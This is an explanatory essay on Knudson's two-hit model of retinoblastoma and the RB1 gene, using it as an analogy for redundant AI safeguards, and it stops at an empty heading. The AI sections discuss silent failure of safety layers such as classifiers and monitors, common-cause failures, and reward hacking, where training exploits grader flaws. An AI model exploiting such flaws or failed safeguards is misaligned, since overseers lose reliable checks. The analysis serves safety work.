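# Knudson's two-hit model and the RB1 gene as a guide to how redundant safeguards fail in AI systems

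## The two-hit idea and what a comparison with AI systems requires

Retinoblastoma is a cancer of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, that arises while the retina is still developing. It affects about one child in every 15,000 to 20,000, usually before the age of five, according to GeneReviews' *Retinoblastoma*, a clinical reference. In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson used the records of 48 patients to argue that a retinoblastoma needs two separate damaging events, or hits. Later work showed that the hits destroy the two copies of a protective gene, RB1. A retinal cell that has lost one copy still behaves normally, but a cell that has lost both can grow into a tumour.

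Knudson's two-hit model of cancer describes how a system with a backup fails, and AI developers depend on backups too. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit the files and networks it can reach, and ask people to review the results. One of these measures can break without any visible consequence while another still works. How much Knudson's model helps explain such failures depends on details in both fields.

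### Genes, copies and hits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Human cells carry their DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a child gets one chromosome of each pair from each parent. A person therefore has two copies, called alleles, of nearly every gene.

The US National Library of Medicine's *What is a gene mutation and how do mutations occur?* defines a mutation as a permanent change in a gene's DNA sequence, ranging from one building block to a large segment of a chromosome. A germline mutation is present from conception, so every cell in the body has it. A somatic mutation arises later in a single cell, and only that cell's descendants share it. A germline mutation need not come from an affected parent, since it can also arise for the first time in an egg or sperm. GeneReviews notes that only about a tenth of retinoblastoma patients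 have an affected relative, though many more have a germline mutation.

The two kinds of gene that matter most in cancer are oncogenes and tumour suppressor genes. An oncogene drives a cell to divide when it is altered. One altered copy is usually enough, because its product promotes division even if the other copy is healthy. A tumour suppressor gene makes a product that restrains growth or protects the DNA, so cancer becomes more likely when that product is missing. De Voer and Valle (2026) call suppressors the cell's "brakes" in *Integrating germline and tumor sequencing to improve hereditary cancer diagnosis and care*. *The RB1 Story* (Berry, Polski and colleagues, 2019) recounts that RB1 was the first human tumour suppressor gene to be described. The RB1 protein holds a cell back from the stage at which it copies its DNA in order to divide.

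Researchers had evidence for such brakes before they found one. From 1969, Henry Harris and his colleagues fused tumour cells with normal cells. Cooper (2000) reports in *Tumor Suppressor Genes* that most of the hybrids could not form tumours in animals. Something from the normal cell was therefore suppressing tumour growth.

Geneticists call a fault dominant if one faulty copy is enough to produce the effect, and recessive if it takes two. Damage to RB1 looks dominant in a family tree. Each child of a carrier, meaning a person born with one disabled copy in every cell, has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy. With few exceptions, more than 99% of people whose inherited copy makes no working protein develop the disease, according to GeneReviews. Inside a cell, however, the same damage is recessive. Cooper points out that every retinal cell in a carrier has the faulty copy, but only a small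 fraction of them turn into tumours.

The two descriptions fit together because one is about a person and the other about a cell. Every cell in a carrier's body starts with one hit. A retina contains a very large number of cells, and a carrier child falls ill if even one of them loses its remaining good copy. According to the US National Cancer Institute, a carrier is much more likely to suffer one further hit in some cell than a non-carrier is to suffer two hits in the same cell. So a fault can be harmless in nearly every place it occurs and still make harm almost certain overall.

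### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, typically in three stages, rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to Dung and Mai (2025) in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, most of a model's abilities come from this stage, but a model fresh from it often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

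In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. An AI evaluator can also score the output against a written set of principles. For programming tasks, the score often comes from automatic tests.

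"Training signal" here means everything that marks some outputs as better than others during training: data, labels, rewards and graders. Any of these can be wrong. RLHF works only if the human raters can recognise good performance and the reward model reflects their preferences. Dung and Mai list both as strong assumptions. If a signal is faulty, a model may learn to earn a high reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

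Safety training is only one of the ways to keep a deployed model from causing harm. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures of the model itself, in how it interprets and pursues a goal, from failures in the software, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. Safety training addresses the first kind. Outside the model, a developer may add a classifier (a smaller program that flags dangerous requests or answers), a sandbox that cuts the model off from real systems, limits on which tools it may use, a second model that monitors the first, and a human reviewer. Each of these is a safeguard layer when it is meant to prevent the same harm as the others.

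### Silent faults and the product rule

Suppose an engineer's mistake makes the classifier let everything through. If safety training still leads the model to refuse dangerous requests, users see no difference and the harm statistics stay flat. The classifier now has a latent fault, one that has occurred but has no visible effect because another safeguard still prevents the harm. A retinal cell with only one working copy of RB1 is in much the same position. Somebody has to test the classifier alone to find such a fault, because the system's overall results will not reveal it.

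We can calculate how much a second safeguard helps. Let p1 be the probability that the first safeguard fails in a dangerous situation, and p2 the probability that the second one does. The probability that both fail is p1 multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. If the failures are independent, this is p1 × p2. The blog post *layered defenses for safety critical* (2014), on embedded software, gives the example of two layers that each work 99.9% of the time. Both then fail in 0.1% × 0.1% of cases, or one in a million. Thousands of tests could pass with at least one layer working every time.

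Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together.

A latent fault raises the chance of harm even without any such link between the layers. Once the first safeguard has failed, p1 is 1 and the chance of harm is p2. In the two-layer example, the risk has risen unnoticed from one in a million to one in a thousand. This is the carrier's situation, and the main reason to think a model from cancer genetics might be useful to people who work on AI.

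### How much literature makes the comparison

No published work appears to apply Knudson's model or RB1 to the training or safeguards of AI systems.

Baldi and Segerie make the broadest comparison between protections in nature and in AI. They observe that human intelligence is dangerous too, and list the layers that keep it in check: genetic, parental, constitutional, social, legal and enforcement. They match each layer with a counterpart in AI. For instance, parental guidance corresponds to fine-tuning and RLHF, and enforcement to shutdown switches and confinement. Their genetic layer refers to inborn empathy and an aversion to harming others, not to paired copies of a gene, and they regard designing an AI equivalent as an open problem. The framework helps sort safeguards into types, but it gives no way to work out how the risk changes when one layer has already failed.

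Related work takes other approaches. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons about diversity and redundancy from the immune system, whose many cell types and receptors each detect different threats. *Advancing System Performance with Redundancy* (2018) discusses biological redundancy alongside a deep-learning architecture, with the aim of improving performance. Cancer appears mostly as a metaphor, as in the forum post *superintelligence is cancer*, where ruthless "super-cells" stand for a runaway AI. Dung and Mai come closest in substance because they ask which safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, but they take their framework from accident research, not genetics.

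*Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) argues that computers cannot at present undergo anything like cancer, because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas of their own, whereas a tumour consists of cells that have stopped cooperating with the body. This objection is a good reason not to describe a misbehaving model as a tumour, but the two-hit model requires only a protective function, a backup for it, and events that can disable each. Whether AI systems meet those conditions must be checked case by case. The evidence on RB1 is strong and there is separate evidence on AI incidents, but the link between them is an inference.

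### Five questions for any case

The comparison requires that the two parts do the same job and that one of them is enough. RB1 meets both conditions, since either copy yields the same protein and one copy makes enough of it for a retinal cell to behave normally. Some other suppressor genes fail the second condition. In the case of PTEN, according to de Voer and Valle, one working copy can fall short, which is called haploinsufficiency. AI safeguards often fail the first condition. *Degeneracy* (2009) distinguishes redundancy, in which identical parts have identical functions, from degeneracy, in which different parts have functions that overlap only partially and only under some conditions. A classifier and a model's trained refusals look much more like degeneracy. Each will catch some requests that the other misses, so if one fails, the requests that only it would have caught get through.

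The next step is to establish whether the first loss is silent. If it has visible effects, someone can repair it before a second fault arrives, and the two-hit model adds little. A silent loss may still be detectable. A blood test can find a carrier's RB1 fault before any tumour exists, and GeneReviews recommends eye examinations every three to four weeks for infants who carry the fault until they are six months old. It also matters whether a loss had no effect or nobody was measuring the right thing, which reports on AI incidents do not always make clear.

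The product rule requires independent failures, and even RB1 does not always meet that condition. Cooper explains that some tumour viruses make proteins that bind to the RB1 protein and block it, so a single infection can disable the output of both healthy copies. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure. AI safeguards can fail in the same way, because one company may use the same data, staff and base model for several of them. In training with AI feedback, the model that learns and the model that scores it can even start from the same weights.

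The comparison also requires specifying the population in which the second fault can occur and the number of chances it gets. In retinoblastoma, the second hit has to strike a cell that already has the first, while the retina is still developing. In an AI system, the unit might be a training run, a deployed copy of a model or a single request, and the choice can change the risk enormously. If one dangerous request in a million causes a double failure, ten million such requests would cause about ten. But each cell acquires its mutations separately, whereas AI systems can be duplicated exactly, as Baldi and Segerie stress. A request that defeats one copy of a model will therefore probably defeat the rest, so the copies can't be counted as independent chances in the way that cells can.

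Finally, the comparison must establish whether a fault only removes a function or also does further harm. The classic RB1 hit only removes a function. A dominant-negative fault is worse, because its product also interferes with the working copy. The protein of another suppressor gene, TP53, operates in groups of four, and de Voer and Valle describe how a faulty member can stop the whole group from binding to DNA. Selection can add to the damage, because a cell that has lost its growth controls divides faster than its neighbours and leaves more descendants. Training also selects, perhaps more strongly. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more frequent, so if a grader has a flaw, training will tend to find it and reward exploiting it. Random mutation does not favour weak spots in this way, so a probability that treats the second fault in an AI system as bad luck could be far too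 low.

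## Knudson's 48 patients and the arithmetic of one and two hits

The incidence of most adult cancers rises steeply with age. In the 1950s several researchers explained this by proposing that a cell must go through six or seven successive changes to become cancerous, but nobody could observe the steps. In *A Personal Sixty-Year Tour of Genetics and Medicine*, Knudson (2005) recalls looking for a simpler case among childhood tumours, because a few of these run in families and can be present at birth. A newborn has had little time to acquire mutations, so very few events, possibly only one, could separate the inherited fault from the tumour. At least one had to occur, because some carriers developed tumours in only one eye and a few developed none, which showed that inheriting the fault was not enough.

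Knudson's 1971 paper drew on the hospital records of 48 children, dating from 1944 to 1969. From these he took each child's age at diagnosis, whether the disease was in one eye or both, family history and, when possible, the number of tumours, according to *Genetics and Cancer*, a university class presentation about the paper (Coley, Lateef and Jones, 2026).

No test could identify a carrier at the time, so Knudson had to sort the patients by whether they had tumours in one eye (unilateral disease) or both (bilateral disease). Knudson (1989), in *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*, estimates that about 40% of all cases are hereditary, including virtually all bilateral cases and 10–15% of unilateral cases. Bilateral patients could therefore stand in for carriers and unilateral patients, less exactly, for non-carriers.

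### A straight line and a curve

Suppose a retina has N cells at risk, and each working copy of a protective gene has a small, constant probability u of failing in any month. In a carrier, every cell has one working copy left. By t months of age, the expected number of cells that have lost it is N × u × t.

In a non-carrier, a cell has to lose both copies. Each copy has failed by age t with probability about ut, so both have failed with probability about (ut)², and the expected number of such cells is about N(ut)². According to Frank's *Dynamics of Cancer* (2007), Charles and Luce-Clausen used this formula in 1942, before Knudson's paper, for skin tumours in mice that they had painted with a cancer-causing chemical.

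When events are rare and independent, the probability that none has happened yet is e raised to minus the expected number. The share of children still free of the disease, S, and its logarithm are therefore:

- Carriers: S = e^(−Nut), so ln S = −Nut
- Non-carriers: S = e^(−N(ut)²), so ln S = −Nu²t²

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, the carriers' data fall along a straight line because ln S is proportional to t, while the non-carriers' curve starts almost flat and gets steeper because ln S is proportional to t². A carrier's monthly risk stays at Nu because the number of cells with one hit doesn't change. A non-carrier's monthly risk is 2Nu²t, which rises with age because cells with one hit accumulate and any of them can take a second hit.

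Knudson plotted the share of patients not yet diagnosed at each age. The bilateral cases fell along a straight line and the unilateral cases along a curve. According to Coley and colleagues, half the bilateral patients were diagnosed by about 9 months and half the unilateral patients by about 28 months. With a constant risk, 25% of the bilateral patients should still be undiagnosed at 18 months and 12.5% at 27 months. For the unilateral patients, the squared formula leaves 84% undiagnosed at 14 months, whereas a straight line through the same halfway point would leave 71%. Among 48 patients, that difference is only a few children.

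A good fit to one curve would be weak evidence even with many more patients. Schinazi (2008), in *The age incidence of any cancer can be explained by a one-mutation model*, proves that a single mutation can reproduce any age pattern if the mutation rate can change with age. For instance, a rate that rises in proportion to age makes the total risk grow as the square of age, just as two hits at a constant rate do.

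Frank agrees that fitting models to data proves little, and sees Knudson's achievement as the comparison between the two forms of the disease. That comparison largely answers Schinazi's point. If the mutation rate rose with age, it would presumably rise in carriers' retinas too and bend their line as well. The two groups differ as expected if carriers need one fewer event. Frank adds that Ashley made essentially the same comparison for inherited and ordinary colon cancer in 1969, in a paper that few people cite.

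### Three tumours per carrier

The number of tumours per patient provides a test that does not depend on age. If second hits strike a carrier's retinal cells at random, the number of tumours should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of m, the probability of exactly k tumours is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Knudson got a good fit with a mean of three.

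With a mean of three tumours per carrier, the probability of having none is e^(−3), or about 5%. About 15% of carriers should have one tumour, 22% two, 22% three and 35% four or more. So chance alone can determine whether someone with the inherited fault becomes a healthy adult or a child with five tumours.

The calculation also predicts how many eyes are affected. If tumours are equally likely in either eye, each eye has a mean of 1.5 tumours and a 22% chance of having none (e^(−1.5)). Both eyes have tumours in about 60% of carriers (0.78 × 0.78), and exactly one eye does in about 35% (2 × 0.22 × 0.78).

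The 5% of carriers who never develop retinoblastoma do not appear in hospital records of the disease. They can be identified from family trees, as healthy adults with an affected child and another affected relative. *Non-ocular cancer in relatives of retinoblastoma patients* identifies 89 carriers among the parents of patients, 19 of whom had never had retinoblastoma. That is 21%, far more than 5%, but carriers had to survive and have children to be counted, so the group over-represents those who never had the disease.

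In one family in the same study, three healthy brothers all had children with retinoblastoma, which is harder to explain by chance. If each brother had an independent 5% chance of escaping the disease, the probability that all three would escape is about one in 8,000. Matsunaga proposed in 1979 that some carriers have an inherent resistance to tumours. A milder mutation shared by the family would also explain the pattern, and a search through many families will find a few unusual ones by chance. General resistance to cancer looks less likely, because of four grandparents who were certainly carriers but had no reported retinoblastoma, three later developed other cancers.

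The mean of three itself may be a little low. GeneReviews' figure of more than 99% for carriers whose faulty copy makes no working protein implies a mean of at least 4.6, since e^(−4.6) is 1%. The two means lead to noticeably different predictions:

| Outcome for a carrier | Mean of 3 tumours | Mean of 4.6 tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 5% | 1% |
| Tumours in one eye | 35% | 18% |
| Tumours in both eyes | 60% | 81% |

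British data support the same conclusion. *Patterns of risk of hereditary retinoblastoma and applications to genetic counselling* (1992) covers 918 cases diagnosed between 1962 and 1985, of which 40% were bilateral and 44% were known to be hereditary. A mean of three tumours per carrier predicts about 23 unilateral carriers for every 40 bilateral patients, which would make 63% of all cases hereditary. A mean of 4.6 predicts about nine, which would make 49% hereditary. The registry's 44% is a minimum, because doctors could easily overlook a carrier with one affected eye and no affected relatives. But Knudson's later estimate that 10–15% of unilateral patients are carriers raises the total only to 46–49%. Old records may well have missed small tumours. The figure of three is therefore approximate, though none of this undermines the idea that second hits are random.

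### A retina that grows

The formulas above treat the retina as a fixed set of cells. Frank points out that Knudson's 1971 theory ignored how the retina develops. It grows from a few cells to millions, and a cell hit early passes the mutation to all its descendants. Knudson, Herbert Hethcote and Barry Brown published a model in 1975 that accounted for this growth, and Hethcote and Knudson published another in 1978.

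Knudson's 1989 lecture sets out the 1978 version. Let a be the total number of cell divisions, around 10 million, and μ the probability of the second hit per division. A carrier then has μ × a tumours on average. If that is three and a is exactly 10 million, μ is 3 × 10^(−7). Knudson gives both numbers only as orders of magnitude, and puts μ at 10^(−6). For non-carriers, the model also needs ν, the probability of the first hit, and b, the number of cells from which the retina starts, around ten. The expected number of tumours is

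μ × ν × a × [ln(a/b) − 1].

The expression in brackets comes to about 13 and represents the effect of growth. If both probabilities are 10^(−6), the formula gives about 130 tumours per million children, and if both are 3 × 10^(−7) it gives about 12. Stark (2016), in *Determining the incidence of the hereditary form of retinoblastoma*, cites a total of about 60 cases per million births, 60% of them non-hereditary. The real figure for non-carriers is therefore about 36 per million, which falls within the model's wide range.

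Shonkwiler, Mistretta and Varma use a simpler model in *A Growth and Division Model for Retinoblastoma*. It starts with a single cell, all cells divide at the same time, and none die. After 22 doublings there are 2^22, or 4,194,304, cells, which is about two million per eye, the number they were aiming for. At each division, one of the two daughter cells has a new mutation in a given copy of the gene with probability p.

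They estimate p, the probability of a hit per division, from the 5% of carriers who develop no tumour. In these carriers, all 4,194,303 divisions must pass without a hit, so (1 − p)^4,194,303 = 0.05. This gives p = 7.14 × 10^(−7) and an average of 2.99 tumours per carrier.

The same p then yields a prediction for non-carriers. In round j of the growth there are 2^(j−1) cells dividing, and the probability of a first hit at each division is about 2p, because there are two good copies to lose. The new one-hit cell goes through another 2^(22−j) − 1 divisions with its descendants, and any of those can bring the second hit. Early first hits are rare but leave a large family of vulnerable cells, while late ones are common but leave a small family. The two effects nearly cancel, so most rounds contribute about equally. Adding up all 22 rounds gives

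2p² × (22 × 2^21 − 2^22 + 1) ≈ 0.000043,

or 43 tumours per million children. A few of these fall in the same child, and the exact calculation by Shonkwiler and colleagues gives 40 affected children per million. A slightly lower p of 6.14 × 10^(−7) gives 30. The observed 36 lies between them. This is better support for two hits than the shape of the age curves, because a mutation rate taken entirely from carriers comes close to the incidence in everyone else.

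But the agreement isn't exact. If carriers average 4.6 tumours, p has to be about 1.1 × 10^(−6), and the prediction for non-carriers rises above 90 per million. The 1978 model can fit both figures because it allows the second hit to be more likely than the first. Later work on RB1 gave a reason to expect this, since a cell with one faulty copy can replace the good one with a duplicate of the faulty one.

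### How much the first hit matters

At 40 cases per million, a carrier's risk is about 24,000 times a non-carrier's (0.95 / 0.00004). At 30 per million, it is about 32,000 times.

Carriers average about 70,000 times as many tumours as non-carriers. The ratio of affected children is lower, at 24,000, because a carrier with three tumours is still one patient. At each division, a cell with one good copy has about one chance in 1.4 million of losing it, and the tumour ratio would be about 1.4 million if it depended on that chance alone. It is smaller by a factor of two because either copy can take the first hit, and by another factor of ten because a one-hit cell multiplies and each descendant is a further chance for the second hit. Copying a silent fault therefore removes part of the protection that a backup provides, and the same formula can be applied to an AI model with a hidden fault that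 developers copy and train further.

The arithmetic also explains why Knudson could treat bilateral patients as carriers. A non-carrier has about a 20 in a million chance of a tumour in a given eye, so unrelated tumours in both eyes would occur in about one child in 2.5 billion. When two rare failures occur together much more often than chance predicts, a shared earlier fault is the most likely explanation.

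Shonkwiler and colleagues' paper overstates the share of carriers who have tumours in both eyes. They calculate that 33.7% of carriers have tumours in one eye and count the remaining 66.3% as bilateral, but that remainder includes the 5% of carriers who have no tumours. Subtracting them gives a bilateral share of about 61%, close to the 60% from the simple Poisson calculation. The correction raises the paper's estimate of how common carriers are from 27 to about 30 per million people and leaves the ratio of risks unchanged.

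### Disputes about the fit

*Mutation theory of carcinogenesis in retinoblastoma* (1976) tested Knudson's hypothesis on 899 cases, nearly 19 times as many as he had. Some findings appeared to differ from what two successive mutations should produce, and the paper criticised both his methods and his model. It proposed instead that the order of the mutations matters, or that there are three of them.

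A third mutation is difficult to rule out by counting. If it were as rare as the others, carriers would still need two more events and their line should curve. If it followed quickly and almost inevitably after the second, it would hardly affect the ages. Knudson accepted this in his 1989 lecture. He wrote that the model puts no limit on the number of mutations in a cancer cell, and he claimed only that two of them are rate-limiting, meaning slow enough to determine when the tumour appears.

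Mastrangelo, De Francesco and colleagues (2008) reject much more in *The retinoblastoma paradigm revisited*. They review published data and argue that unilateral and bilateral patients do not differ in age at diagnosis, that bilateral disease is not always hereditary, and that familial cases are unilateral far more often than two hits would predict. If they are right about age, the contrast on which the 1971 paper rests would disappear. The excess of unilateral familial cases threatens the model less, because families with milder mutations would produce it. They also doubt that RB1 mutations cause the disease at all, but the direct evidence from tumours is heavily against them on this point.

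Toki, Yonekura and colleagues (2025) make the most recent challenge in *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes*. They calculate that two hits during the growth of the retina would produce only about a tenth of the non-hereditary cases that doctors see. They think nobody noticed this shortfall because Knudson's plot shows each group as a percentage of its own patients. Both lines therefore start at 100%, even though the disease affects nearly every child in one group and one in 25,000 in the other.

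They are right about the plot, but the tenfold shortfall seems to depend on how they count. Their equations track the average number of two-hit cells, including the descendants of each mutated cell. They then treat an average of 0.89 such cells per eye as an 89% chance of disease in that eye. But one early mutation can leave thousands of descendants, so a few retinas can account for most of that average. With the rates they use, the expected number of separate second hits is only about 0.07 per eye, too few to give most carriers a tumour. Shonkwiler and colleagues count separate mutations, which requires a rate about 15 times higher, and their prediction for non-carriers has no such shortfall.

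Toki and colleagues' objection about timing is more serious. The retina acquires nearly all its cells before birth, but doctors diagnose a tumour months or years later, when it has grown large enough for someone to notice. Toki and colleagues estimate a typical delay of about 12 months for bilateral cases. They attribute the straight line to this delay and to the fact that doctors can diagnose a tumour only after birth. For unilateral cases, they could not reproduce the observed ages by assuming that mutations occur only while the retina is growing, even at a higher rate. They propose that the second hit often comes after birth, when the retina has stopped growing, through a separate process with a higher mutation rate. Whether or not that process exists, the age at diagnosis is a poor guide to when the second hit occurred. The tumour counts and the incidence in non-carriers are more reliable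 evidence for the two-hit model, since neither depends on the delay.

### What the numbers could not identify

Even a perfect fit to the patients' ages would not have shown whether the two hits struck the same gene. The calculation for non-carriers assumed that both hits strike copies of one gene, which gives an expected number of tumours of N × (ut)². If they struck two different genes, with failure rates u1 and u2, the expected number would be N × u1 × u2 × t². Both formulas grow as t², so Knudson could not have distinguished them from any set of ages. He also could not have used the ages to locate either gene in the DNA.

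The idea that both hits affect the same gene predates Knudson's 1971 paper. In a discussion published in 1970 and quoted by Frank, DeMars suggested that people in some cancer-prone families inherit a recessive fault in one copy of a gene, and that tumours appear when a cell loses the other copy as well. Knudson dates his own proposal of the idea to 1978.

Other specialists were cautious for some time. Stark reports that Vogel, who reviewed the genetics of retinoblastoma in 1979, had reservations about how Knudson justified the model but found it hard to avoid concluding that the inherited disease needs two independent events. Suckling, Fitzgerald and colleagues, in *The incidence and epidemiology of retinoblastoma in New Zealand*, a survey of 30 years of cases, still regarded the number of events as unsolved. They thought the initial mutation might be followed by another mutation, a specific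 change on chromosome 13 or possibly something in the environment. To decide between these, researchers had to find the gene and examine both copies in tumour cells.

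## The RB1 gene: how the second copy is lost and what follows

According to Berry and colleagues, David Comings proposed in 1973 that the two hits are the loss of both alleles of a single gene. To test this, researchers had to locate the gene roughly and then tell its two copies apart in tumour cells. They located it through a small number of children with retinoblastoma who lacked a piece of chromosome 13 in every cell. The missing pieces all included a band called 13q14.

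### Finding the gene

The gene for esterase D, an enzyme unrelated to the disease, is in the same band. Some people inherit a slightly different form of the enzyme from each parent. Their cells make both forms, so each form can serve as a label for one copy of the chromosome. In 1983 Godbout and colleagues studied six patients of this kind. The patients' normal cells made both forms, but four of the six tumours made only one, so that stretch of one chromosome had been lost or had stopped working. The other two tumours don't contradict Comings, because a small mutation in the cancer gene would leave the esterase D gene intact.

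Another patient, described in Knudson's 1989 lecture, showed which copy a tumour loses. The patient's normal cells made half the usual amount of esterase D, which suggested a hidden deletion on one chromosome 13. The tumour had only one chromosome 13 and made no esterase D, so it had kept the damaged chromosome and lost the good one. This was evidence that both hits had struck the same place, which ages at diagnosis could not show.

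Also in 1983, Webster Cavenee and colleagues introduced a more general test. They used DNA markers, places on the chromosome where the sequence commonly differs between people. A person with two different versions of a marker is heterozygous for it. In at least half of the retinoblastomas, the group found both versions in the patient's blood but only one in the tumour, a change geneticists call loss of heterozygosity.

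Researchers identified the RB1 gene in 1986. Thaddeus Dryja and colleagues found that a DNA fragment from chromosome 13 was missing from 2 of 37 tumours. Friend and colleagues searched the neighbouring DNA and picked out a sequence that is nearly the same in all mammals, a sign that it does something important. It matched a messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene, which was present in every normal tissue they tested but absent from retinoblastomas. Researchers later found small mutations within RB1 in tumours that had no deletion, which made it very unlikely that the real target was another gene nearby.

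### How the protein holds a cell back

The RB1 protein, usually written pRB, acts during G1, the period when a cell grows before copying its DNA in S phase. It binds to E2F, a family of proteins that would otherwise switch on the genes needed for division. When the cell receives signals to grow, two enzymes, CDK4 and CDK6, attach phosphate groups to pRB. *Exploring the Genetic Orchestra of Cancer*, a review of cancer genes, explains that pRB then releases E2F and the cell can enter S phase.

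A healthy cell inactivates pRB, which restrains E2F, every time it divides. A cell with one good copy of RB1 makes less pRB but can still hold E2F back. If both copies fail, nothing restrains E2F, even without a growth signal.

Other faults can disable pRB even when both copies of RB1 are healthy. *At-Risk Populations for Osteosarcoma* (Calvert, Randall and colleagues, 2012), a review of inherited risks for this bone cancer, notes that some tumours make too much CDK4 or its partner, cyclin D1. The excess keeps pRB switched off, so the second copy of the gene doesn't help.

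Not every cell without pRB becomes cancerous. *Retinoblastoma: Etiology, Modeling, and Treatment* (Kaewkhaw and Rojanaporn, 2020) reviews experiments in which researchers removed pRB from developing human retina. The progenitor cells, which give rise to the other types, died, and most of the specialised cells remained unable to divide. Only the cones, the cells that detect colour, began dividing again and resisted death. Maturing cones naturally contain a lot of MDM2, which promotes the breakdown of p53, a protein that can make an abnormal cell destroy itself. The two copies of RB1 are therefore not a cell's only protection, and losing both is most dangerous in a cell where another safeguard is already weak.

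### Why the second hit is more likely than the first

Knudson predicted in 1978 that the second hit could be a small mutation in the gene, deletion of a piece of the chromosome, loss of the whole chromosome, or mitotic recombination. In mitotic recombination, the two partner chromosomes exchange segments as a cell prepares to divide. A cell with one good and one faulty copy of RB1 can then produce one daughter cell with two good copies and another with two faulty ones. A cell can also lose the chromosome carrying the good copy and duplicate the one carrying the faulty copy.

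Francis, Richards and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Changes in Retinoblastoma beyond RB1*, sequenced 83 tumours from eyes that surgeons had removed. They could identify the loss of both copies in 66:

| How the tumour lost both copies of RB1 | Tumours |
|---|---|
| A mutation in one copy, then loss of heterozygosity | 38 |
| A separate mutation in each copy | 15 |
| Deletion of both copies | 10 |
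| Chemical silencing of the gene, with loss of heterozygosity | 2 |
| An inherited partial deletion, then loss of heterozygosity | 1 |

Loss of heterozygosity accounts for 41 of the 66, or 62%, a little below the usual estimate of about 70%. In 31 of the 42 tumours where Francis and colleagues could examine this loss in detail, the cells still had two copies of the region, but the copies were identical and both faulty. The researchers suggest that retinal cells may need two copies of some other gene on chromosome 13, which would favour cells that duplicate the faulty chromosome over cells that simply lose the good one.

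These events make the second hit more likely than the first. A cell with one hit may lose its only good copy of RB1 if it replaces one copy with a duplicate of the other, while a cell with two good copies would still have two after the same event. In the 53 tumours that began with an ordinary mutation, the second hit was another mutation in 15 and loss of heterozygosity in 38. Assuming that new mutations strike either copy at the same rate, the second hit was about 3.5 times (53/15) as likely as it would have been through new mutations alone.

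This may explain why the growth model of Shonkwiler and colleagues predicts too many non-hereditary cases when both hits are equally likely and carriers average 4.6 tumours. The prediction falls to the observed 36 per million children if the second hit is about 2.8 times as likely as the first. That ratio, which is based on disease rates, is reasonably close to the 3.5 from tumour DNA. The tumour figure is probably somewhat high because it leaves out large deletions, which can also be first hits.

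*Retinoblastoma and mosaic 13q deletion* describes such a case. The child had lost part of chromosome 13 in some cells of the blood, mouth and healthy retina. The second hit, a change of a single DNA letter, was present only in the tumour. Francis and colleagues also examined one tumour from each eye of two carriers. In each patient, the two tumours shared the inherited fault but had different second hits. One patient had loss of heterozygosity in one eye and a small mutation in the other. The second hits had evidently occurred independently, as Knudson's arithmetic assumes.

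Restoring an AI safeguard from a faulty backup would be a comparable failure. Routine copying between two working systems is harmless, but once one is faulty, the same operation can overwrite the last working version. Estimates of how likely the second failure is should therefore include operations that could not have caused the first.

### What changes after one hit and after two

A first hit does not help a retinal cell outgrow its neighbours. Toki and colleagues model this by giving normal and one-hit cells the same growth rate. After the second hit, a cell can keep dividing when it should have stopped, and all its descendants inherit the defect. These cells can form a clone large enough for a doctor to see.

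For a long time researchers could not observe this sequence in human tissue. Mice are a poor substitute, because two related proteins, p107 and p130, make up for missing pRB. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma*, instead used organoids, small pieces of retina-like tissue grown from stem cells. They made the stem cells from cells in the urine of a boy who had tumours in both eyes and a single DNA letter missing from one copy of RB1. In some of the stem cells they disabled the other copy by gene editing, using the same single-letter change that was the second hit in the child with the chromosome deletion.

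At 30 days the normal, one-hit and two-hit organoids looked alike. From day 45, tumours appeared in the two-hit organoids but not in the others. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of patients, because the one-hit and two-hit cells came from the same boy and differed mainly in the edit. The stem cells had a normal cell cycle even with no detectable pRB, so the loss had visible effects only once the cells started to form a retina.

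A first hit that causes no tumour can still have effects that a sensitive enough test will detect. Li and colleagues found altered gene activity in the one-hit organoids, and pores made up 5.1% of their tissue, compared with 3% in normal organoids and 6.1% in those with two hits. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal analysis of retinal cell state transitions in RB1-deficient retinal organoids*, saw a larger effect in one of their two one-hit cell lines. That line came from a patient and made unusually little pRB. Some of its progenitor cells divided too often, and the organoids grew larger than normal and frequently developed benign-looking lesions. The other line made a nearly normal amount of pRB and did not overgrow. The two lines also differed in the rest of their DNA, so low pRB may not be the whole explanation.

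Ye and colleagues also showed that cells with two hits can be malignant. They transplanted cells from two-hit organoids into the eyes of ten mice, and seven developed tumours. When they moved cells from those tumours into five more mice, all five developed tumours, which had a higher share of dividing cells than the first ones. Transplanted normal cells produced no tumours.

The same experiments bear on when the second hit must happen. Earlier work had traced retinoblastoma to maturing cones. Ye and colleagues found abnormal division in younger cells that had just begun to become cones, a stage they could detect in the two-hit organoids only before day 70. They propose that a tumour starts in these young cells if the second hit comes before they form, and in maturing cones if it comes later. They did not test the later timing directly, because all cells in their two-hit organoids lacked pRB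 from the beginning. Results also vary between laboratories. One group that Ye and colleagues cite deleted RB1 and saw cells die without forming tumours.

### Retinomas and later changes

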